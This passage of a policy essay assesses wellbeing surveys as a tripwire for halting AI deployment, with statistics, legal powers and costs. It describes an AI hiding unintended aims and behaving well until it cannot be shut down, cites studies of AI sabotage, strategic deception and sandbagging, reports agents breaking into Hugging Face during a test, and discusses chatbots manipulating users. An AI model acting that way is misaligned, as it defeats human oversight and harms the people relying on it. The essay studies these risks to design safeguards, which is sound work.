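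### Which harms would appear in time?

A lagging indicator can still be useful if the harm builds up slowly and people can undo it. The table gives a rough judgement of whether a wellbeing survey would show each of the main dangers early enough to prevent most of the damage.

| Danger | What a survey would probably show | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | A lasting fall among people who lose work, but a small one in the average | Often, if analysts look at the affected groups |
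| Loneliness and dependence on chatbots | A slow fall, if people notice what they have lost | Perhaps |
| Manipulation | Little, or even a rise | Probably not |
| Concentration of power | Little while incomes rise, and less honest answers if people become afraid | Probably not |
| Cyberattacks | A short dip, or nothing if services recover before the next interviews | No |
| Engineered diseases | Fear and grief among the survivors | No |
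| Loss of human control over AI | Steady or rising scores until control is gone | No |

Job loss is the AI danger that a wellbeing survey is most likely to detect, but the early damage may be confined to small groups. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an international scientific report found early signs that total employment might not fall, while demand for entry-level workers in creative jobs was declining. That decline could be very bad for young illustrators without visibly changing a country's average wellbeing.

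An engineered pandemic is the clearest example of a danger that wellbeing data could miss, because surveys leave out the dead. Suppose a pandemic killed 5% of the world's people, and those who died had averaged 4.3 on the ladder, compared with 5.3 for the whole world. If nobody else's answer changed, the average would rise to 5.35. Grief would lower it, but only by 0.1, even if one survivor in ten had lost a husband or wife and scored a full point lower. The example tripwire might therefore not go off after one of the worst disasters in history.

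### A system that behaves well until nobody can stop it

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. The hardest version for a wellbeing tripwire goes like this:

1. Training leaves an AI system with aims its developers didn't intend, and nobody notices.
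2. The system is capable enough to predict that its developers would retrain it or shut it down if they found out.
3. It therefore behaves well, and makes itself very useful, for as long as people can still stop it.
4. Companies and governments rely on it more and more. Incomes rise, medicine improves and people rate their lives more highly.
5. Eventually the system controls enough computers, money or weapons that nobody can shut it down, and it no longer has a reason to behave well.

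Wellbeing falls only after the fifth step. During the fourth step, average wellbeing moves further from the threshold, so the tripwire looks safest just before it fails. Yudkowsky raised the same problem with Hibbard's plan to build machines that value human happiness.

Good survey results would not even make this danger less likely. If *H* stands for several years of high wellbeing, then

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous} \mid H)}{P(\text{safe} \mid H)} = \frac{P(H \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(H \mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

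Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous. If a dangerous system would harm people carelessly from the start, the chance of several years of high wellbeing might be 40%, compared with 95% for a safe system. Seeing those good years would lower the chance of danger from 10% to about 4.5%. But if a dangerous system would wait for an opportunity to cause harm, high wellbeing would be as likely as with a safe system, and the chance of danger would stay at 10% however many good years passed.

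Some evidence supports parts of this story. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) cites studies in which AI systems sabotaged human control, deceived people strategically or did badly on tests to hide what they could do. It adds that researchers don't yet know which combinations of behaviour would show that a system was approaching loss of control rather than failing one particular test. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, so good behaviour in a laboratory is weaker evidence than it looks.

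Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Any of the five steps could fail. For example, training might not produce lasting hidden aims, or a system might act too early and get caught. A failed attempt would be a valuable warning, but people would find it in security logs rather than wellbeing surveys.

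In July 2026, for example, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after finding an unauthorised way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

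OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot", but no population survey could have registered it, because hardly anyone's life got worse. A tripwire on deployment wouldn't have applied either, because the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Even with good logs, someone would have to decide which incidents point to something worse and what should happen next. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists both as open research problems.

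### Comfortable but powerless

People could also lose control of AI without any system deceiving them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, where an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how the passive kind could happen to a whole society. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people wanted. Nobody would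 have to plan this, because companies that kept humans in charge of every decision would tend to lose to faster competitors.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

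A wellbeing survey could easily miss relative disempowerment. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while the share that people controlled fell from nearly all to a fifth. People would be about twice as rich. If the link between income and ladder scores that Deaton found among Americans held, the average score would rise by 0.41 × ln 2, or about 0.28 points. The actual rise might be smaller, since national averages often respond less to growth than comparisons between individuals suggest, but nothing in the calculation would lower the score. People might also stop wanting influence they could no longer have, an example of adaptive preferences.

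Absolute disempowerment would probably lower average wellbeing, but by then people would have little power to do anything about it. The average might not fall at all, because, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, entertainment and mood-improving drugs could be plentiful while necessities became unaffordable.

Kulveit and colleagues would count people's loss of influence as an enormous loss of human potential even if those people were content. That view is persuasive if self-government is valuable in itself. Even a hedonist has a practical reason to care who is in charge, because people with no influence have no way to object if their comfortable lives get worse.

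The scenario depends on how people react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If people went on strike or voted against AI early on, they might disrupt its progress, and their discontent could appear in surveys while they still had some influence.

Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting disempowerment directly, using measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely consumed culture still comes from humans. These figures could change for years before anyone felt worse off.

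### Conversations that people like

A smaller loss of control can happen in a single conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution, declared their partners "toxic" or wrote intimate messages that users sent word for word.

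Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases of each type occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. These figures describe the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody did afterwards.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had adopted Claude's moral judgements or acted on its advice, often with regret. One user told Claude "it wasn't me" after sending a message it had drafted. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations more favourably than average.

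A thumbs up rates one conversation rather than the user's life as a whole, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Still, the pattern suggests that a wellbeing tripwire could miss some harms, because people can't report a harm they don't recognise. Even a harm they did recognise could be too rare to change average wellbeing.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or better models may have led to fewer complaints about ordinary mistakes, so that troubling conversations made up a larger share of the sample.

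### Those nobody can ask

Gallup doesn't interview children under 15, and no survey can include people who haven't been born. This matters most for permanent harms. If today's adults handed over control of AI in exchange for higher incomes, average reported wellbeing could rise for decades while their grandchildren inherited a world they couldn't change. If AI caused human extinction, most of the loss might be the lives of people who would otherwise have been born later.

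Animals can suffer but can't rate their lives on the survey's ladder. AI might help farmers pack more chickens into each shed, or help scientists make meat substitutes good enough to replace chicken farming. The ladder average wouldn't reflect the effect on the chickens in either case. People could answer on behalf of animals and future generations, but then the survey would no longer rely only on people judging their own lives, which is one of its main attractions.

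### What capability tests and incident reports miss

The case for wellbeing data is strongest for harms that other warning systems are bad at detecting. A model could make a hundred million people slightly lonelier while staying below every capability threshold in its developer's safety policy. Incident reports wouldn't catch this either, because there would be no specific incident to report.

Companies also see only some of their products' effects. Anthropic says its safeguards mostly examine individual exchanges, so they may miss harms that develop over many conversations. A company knows even less about people who don't use its product, such as someone whose friends now prefer talking to chatbots, but a survey can include these people.

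Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Enhancing workplace safety* found mixed and generally weak evidence for using leading indicators in workplaces. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says no real-time indicators would give early warning of rapid gains in AI capability. It suggests that companies should report how much of their research AI agents do. Those reports would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether people's lives were getting better or worse.

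### Could anyone still reverse the deployment?

A late warning can still help if people have time to act on it. The condition is

$$t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{lock-in}}$$

where each time runs in months. The first is how long it takes to confirm a fall after the harm begins, the second is how long a response takes, and the third is how long it takes for the harm to become practically irreversible.

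In the earlier example, the tripwire went off 33 months after the harm began, and a six-month review would bring the total to 39. If AI did 5% of a country's work when the harm began and that share doubled every year, it would be doing 5% × 2^(39/12), or about 48%, by the end of the review. The government could still order a halt, but that would stop nearly half of the country's work.

Taking a model out of use is sometimes technically easy. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and after the Hugging Face incident it quarantined the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of the model mainly responsible. But if a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies.

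Social changes can be harder to undo. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace, possibly before AI can do the work. After three years, there might be too few trained people to take the work back. But a late response may still be worthwhile for harms such as loneliness among teenagers. Australia's higher age limit for social media came very late, but it could still help children who had not yet joined.

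Withdrawing an AI system could also make people unhappy at first. Sharma and colleagues found users who called Claude their partner, relied on it for everyday decisions or became distressed at the thought of losing access. If a government shut down a chatbot that millions of people depended on, the next survey might show a further fall in wellbeing, even if most of them would eventually be better off without it.

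## What would the most defensible design look like?

The example tripwire stops new releases when a single worldwide number falls. A stronger scheme would track countries and groups separately, check people's answers against official records, and respond to a fall with an inquiry first instead of a halt. It could start with the 30 most populous countries, which have about three-quarters of the world's people. In each, interviewers would question 5,000 randomly chosen people a year, a quarter of them each season.

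### What it would measure

| Part of the design | Weakness it answers |
|---|---|
| A separate series for each country | A collapse in one country barely moves the world average |
| Series for age groups, and for occupations more and less exposed to AI | Harm to teenagers or translators disappears in a national average |
| The share of people at or below a low score, fixed separately for each country | Gains among comfortable people can hide losses among miserable ones |
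| Questions about yesterday's feelings, loneliness and whether life feels worthwhile | The ladder leans towards money and status |
| Suicide, mortality and employment records | Stricter standards, question order and false answers distort surveys |
| A panel of people who also rate their lives a year earlier | The best life people can imagine may change |
| Pictures and vignettes that stay the same every year | People may start using number scales differently |
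| A split-sample test before any change of method | A switch from phone to web can look like a fall in wellbeing |

The baseline could be Gallup's average for the five years before anyone proposed the scheme, since nobody can lower scores that have already been recorded. Five years of 1,000 interviews each are also about as precise as one year of 5,000. The new survey would have to keep Gallup's methods, or measure how any changes to them affect the scores.

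Analysts would update the average every quarter, using data from the latest four quarters. If wellbeing suddenly fell by 0.3 points, the average would be down more than 0.2 points after three quarters. Processing would take another three months, so the fall would be public about a year after it began, compared with 33 months for the example tripwire.

Records are cruder than surveys, but they can detect some harms. In a country of 50 million people with an annual suicide rate of 10 per 100,000, about 5,000 people die by suicide each year. Chance alone gives the change between two years a standard error of about √(5,000 + 5,000) = 100 deaths. A 5% rise would be 250 deaths, which is hard to attribute to chance, although real counts vary somewhat more than this calculation allows. Suicide figures can be slow to arrive, since in England a coroner has to hold an inquest before a death can be registered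 as suicide. Employment figures arrive monthly, but they don't show whether people are lonely.

### When it would act

The scheme would publish its thresholds in advance and require two of three signals before opening a formal inquiry:

1. The main survey shows lower life evaluations or more people in misery.
2. A separate survey, run by the national statistics office, shows worse feelings, more loneliness or less sense of purpose.
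3. Suicide, mortality or employment records get worse.

The ladder and the questions about yesterday shouldn't count as two separate signals when the same interviewer asks both, because a single change in method could shift the answers to both.

Suppose each signal gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary years and has an 80% chance of catching the kind of harm the scheme is looking for. If the signals err independently, the chance that at least two go off is

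$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With *p* = 0.05 this is 0.7%, and with *p* = 0.8 it is 90%. Requiring two of the three signals therefore gives fewer false alarms and fewer misses than relying on any one of them. It would also let the main survey use a lower threshold. With 5,000 interviews, a threshold set at a fall of about 0.1 points has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm.

It is reasonable to assume that survey errors won't affect the other signals, since a badly designed new questionnaire doesn't change death certificates. But the signals aren't independent in a recession, which could set off all three at once. If two signals go off, that is good evidence that people's lives have got worse, but someone still has to find out the cause.

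The response would then depend on what they find:

| Step | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Check | One signal | Statisticians look for errors and commission extra interviews |
| Inquiry | Two signals | An independent panel investigates for up to six months, and companies have to share usage data and release new models region by region |
| Limits | The panel finds that AI probably contributed substantially | The government limits new releases, or particular features or age groups, for six months at a time |
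| Halt | A severe fall, strong evidence that AI is the main cause, and no narrower measure that would work in time | Companies withdraw the systems or go back to earlier versions |

Across 30 countries, chance would cause about four unnecessary checks a year and one unnecessary inquiry every four or five years. The scheme should also apply the cumulative-sum rule to the main survey, so that a slow decline can start a check.

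Gradual steps also give companies less reason to nudge a number past a threshold.

### Stopping drug trials and withdrawing drugs

Medical researchers have long had to decide when to stop something that may be hurting people. In many large trials, an independent data monitoring board reviews results during the trial that the people running it usually can't see. If a board tested the results five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false alarm would be about 14%, so boards require stronger evidence, especially early on.

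In 2002 the board of the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone treatment in 16,608 women past menopause, recommended stopping the trial about three years early. The increase in breast cancer had crossed a limit the researchers set in advance, and an index of the treatment's main risks and benefits also pointed to net harm. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were 8 more cases of invasive breast cancer, 8 more strokes and 7 more cases of coronary heart disease, against 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. These differences were too small for any doctor to have noticed in their own patients.

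This is close to a rule requiring two signals, and it worked. But the average age in the trial was 63, and later analyses found a better balance of risks for women who started treatment nearer menopause. Some of the younger women who gave up hormones after the news may have been better off continuing, which is a reason to check the effects on different groups before restricting anything for everyone.

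A country has no equivalent of the placebo group that trial boards rely on. Drug regulators are in a more similar position once a medicine is on sale, and their record is worse than that of trial boards. The painkiller Vioxx was approved in 1999. A trial published the next year found that people taking it had more heart attacks than people taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck, the manufacturer, argued that naproxen protected the heart. The American regulator strengthened the warning in 2002, but Merck did not withdraw Vioxx until 2004, after a comparison with a placebo showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk. Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

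Merck withdrew Vioxx later than it should have, but the delay was not unusual. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) reviewed 462 medicines withdrawn because of harmful reactions, and found a median gap of six years between the first report of harm and the first withdrawal. An AI company could blame something else even more easily than Merck could. The panel therefore needs the power to order a study as soon as a signal appears, a power the US Food and Drug Administration has had since 2007.

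### A recession alarm that went off too soon

The Sahm rule is probably the best-known tripwire in economics. It signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low in the previous 12 months. The economist Claudia Sahm designed it in 2019 to trigger government stimulus, because the official committee that dates recessions often doesn't identify one until it is over.

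The Sahm rule has an excellent record for such a simple rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), it went off by the fourth month of each of the nine American recessions since 1960. It gave one false alarm, in November 1976, when no recession was under way or soon followed. Twice it went off before a recession and again after the recession had begun.

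In July 2024 the indicator rose from 0.43 to 0.53. Sahm didn't believe the country was in a recession, and the economy kept growing for the rest of the year. About a third of the rise in unemployment over the previous year had come from people entering or re-entering the labour force rather than losing their jobs. If Congress had tied automatic payments to the rule, the government would have sent out stimulus money the economy didn't need.

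The Congressional Research Service points out that the rule is based on a historical pattern, with no theory to guarantee it. A wellbeing threshold would have even less support, because nobody has confirmed a case of AI lowering a country's wellbeing, whereas Sahm could draw on eight recessions since 1960 when she designed the rule.

Employ America, an economic policy group, complains that people became fixated on whether the indicator was just above or just below 0.5. It describes an alternative by Michaillat and Saez, in which the probability of recession rises steadily from 0% when a related indicator is at 0.3 to 100% when it is at 0.8, so readings of 0.49 and 0.51 give nearly the same probability. A wellbeing scheme could likewise accompany each yes-or-no signal with a probability that lives have got worse.

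### Have governments acted on wellbeing data?

Several governments have promised to take wellbeing into account, although none of the best-known examples includes a number that forces a decision.

In 2019, New Zealand presented a "Wellbeing Budget" with NZ$1.9 billion for mental health. An official inquiry had called for a large expansion of mental health services only months earlier, so the government might well have funded them anyway. In 2020, the country passed a law requiring governments to state their wellbeing objectives in the budget. The government elected in 2023 dropped the wellbeing label.

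Wales went further in 2015 with a law that requires public bodies to pursue seven wellbeing goals and created a commissioner to speak up for future generations. The commissioner, who can only advise, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The first minister cancelled it in 2019, citing the cost and the damage to the environment. The law probably strengthened the case against the road, but no survey result decided the outcome.

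The UK Treasury has put a monetary value on wellbeing, which is more useful for a tripwire. Its 2021 guidance for officials who assess policies values one point of life satisfaction, for one person for one year, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Ministers can still choose a policy that scores badly, and no major decision is widely known to have depended on the figure.

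These cases suggest that a government will readily publish wellbeing data but not change its plans in response. The strongest argument for a mandatory inquiry is that a minister couldn't quietly ignore the data the way everyone did in Egypt in 2008.

### Automatic halt or mandatory review?

The Treasury's price allows a rough comparison. Suppose average wellbeing falls by 0.2 points in a country of 50 million people. Over the six months of an inquiry, the loss is worth

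$$0.2 \times 50{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \times £13{,}000 = £65 \text{ billion}$$

Suppose also that the country produces £2 trillion a year and that withdrawing AI for six months would cut output over that period by 2%, or £20 billion. Assume, generously, that if AI was causing the harm, a halt would end it at once. The inquiry might cost £50 million, which is too little to matter here.

In the earlier example, a fall of this kind had about a one in six chance of being due to AI. An automatic halt would then be a mistake five times out of six, at £20 billion each time, so the expected cost of mistakes is about £17 billion. Waiting for the review would be a mistake one time in six. That mistake would cost £45 billion (the £65 billion of harm minus the £20 billion saved by not halting), so the expected cost is £7.5 billion. The review is better, even though a single miss costs more than twice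 as much as a false alarm.

The answer changes if AI is more likely to be responsible or the fall is larger. On these assumptions:

- A halt is worthwhile if there is more than a 31% chance that AI caused a fall of 0.2 points. An inquiry that raised the chance to 50% would justify one.
- With a one in six chance, an automatic halt beats a review once the fall exceeds about 0.37 points.
- If a war had just begun and the chance that AI was responsible dropped to 5%, the fall would have to exceed 1.2 points.

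A pause on new releases is harder to judge. If it cost £1 billion and prevented only a tenth of the harm, because existing systems would keep running, it would be worthwhile if the chance were above 15%. That threshold is just below one in six, so reasonable people could disagree about whether to make the pause automatic.

All of these costs are guesses, and the cost of a halt is the most doubtful. People who rely on AI would miss it. If a halt made the whole population 0.05 points less satisfied for six months, it would cost another £16 billion, and would then be justified only if there were at least a 56% chance that AI was to blame. The calculation also ignores harm that becomes irreversible during the inquiry, which would lower that threshold. But this supports an automatic halt only for dangers that develop faster than an inquiry can, and a wellbeing survey wouldn't detect most of those.

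### Rating the product

A national survey can show that something is wrong, but usually not which product to change. *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, by the blogger amandango, proposes asking people how each interaction with an AI system made them feel, whether they felt more able to make their own choices, and whether they achieved what they wanted. The dashboard would then rank products publicly to push companies to compete on wellbeing.

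It is sensible to use several measures, since they fit different theories of wellbeing. amandango accepts that long-term data would be better and regards ratings after each conversation as a practical compromise. But the conversations with Claude that gave people false beliefs got better ratings than average, so a manipulative product could do well in a ranking based on these ratings. The ranking would also leave out everyone who doesn't use the product.

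A public ranking is also designed to be a target, which makes it a poor signal for a tripwire. The questions would be more useful if an outside pollster put them to randomly chosen users and contacted the same people again six months later. An inquiry could then compare the answers across products. Companies would have to supply the user lists under strict privacy rules, and they shouldn't be allowed to train models on the answers.

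### Who could order a halt?

Deployment can be stopped. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the American government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

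The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. A country that halted AI deployment because its people were lonely would have the same problem if they could switch to a foreign chatbot.

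The episode is weaker evidence about the halt a wellbeing tripwire would require. The models had been public for three days, so hardly any business could have come to depend on them, and older models stayed available. Withdrawing a system after three years would be far more disruptive.

The process was also a poor model for a tripwire. The order didn't specify the security concern, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order relied on the Export Control Reform Act, a national security law that is an unlikely basis for acting on life satisfaction.

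In late June the government used its influence again, this time without an order. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, the first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, and the White House cleared a wider launch in early July after technical testing, DW reported. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* objects that the government is now approving releases in secret and without clear authority from Congress. It calls for a power to restrict models temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. The rules were still unpublished in October, Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

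The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would create a more orderly power. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request to the secretary wouldn't suspend the order. Officials would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or switching users to an earlier version. In late November the bill's sponsor was still trying to pass it before the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

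The bill's steps would suit a wellbeing scheme better than its triggers would. The triggers include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage, and AI systems that resist shutdown or hide what they are doing. A chatbot that made millions of people lonelier while working as its developer intended would not meet the triggers.

European law comes closer, because *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use this power and to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, though it prefers to start with technical discussions, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*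 reproduces, covers harm to public health or to "the society as a whole". A large fall in wellbeing could plausibly count, but the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which a bad survey result alone would not show.

No government can recall a model once its weights are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at certain chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

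The people who measure wellbeing should not have the power to order a halt. An international foundation or UN body could commission the surveys from Gallup and national statistics offices, and publish the anonymised answers for outsiders to check. The analysts would decide how to handle all missing data and changes of method before they saw the latest average, which would have prevented much of what went wrong at Doing Business. A separate panel would run inquiries and make public recommendations. Only governments could limit or halt AI, and they would have to explain publicly why they rejected the panel's advice if they did so.

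### What it would cost

The Global Flourishing Study, a rough guide to the price, had a budget of about $43.4 million for five yearly waves in 22 countries. With about 200,000 people in each wave, that is roughly $43 per interview, or more once people drop out. Long home visits in remote areas could cost more, so $50 to $100 per interview is a reasonable range.

| Item | Yearly cost for 30 countries |
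|---|---|
| 150,000 main interviews | $7.5 million to $15 million |
| 150,000 interviews for the separate survey | $7.5 million to $15 million |
| 60,000 panel interviews | $3 million to $6 million |
| Split-sample tests and extra interviews after a signal | $2 million to $4 million |
| Statisticians, records and the standing panel | $10 million |
| Total | $30 million to $50 million |

Countries whose statistics offices already run a suitable survey would avoid much of the second cost. Extending the scheme to 140 countries would raise the total to between $100 million and $200 million a year.

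The Treasury values one point of wellbeing for one person for a year at roughly $17,000, so the $50 million version would pay for itself if it prevented a loss of that size for about 3,000 people. A single mistaken halt could cost as much as centuries of that spending, so saving money on the interviews would be a false economy.
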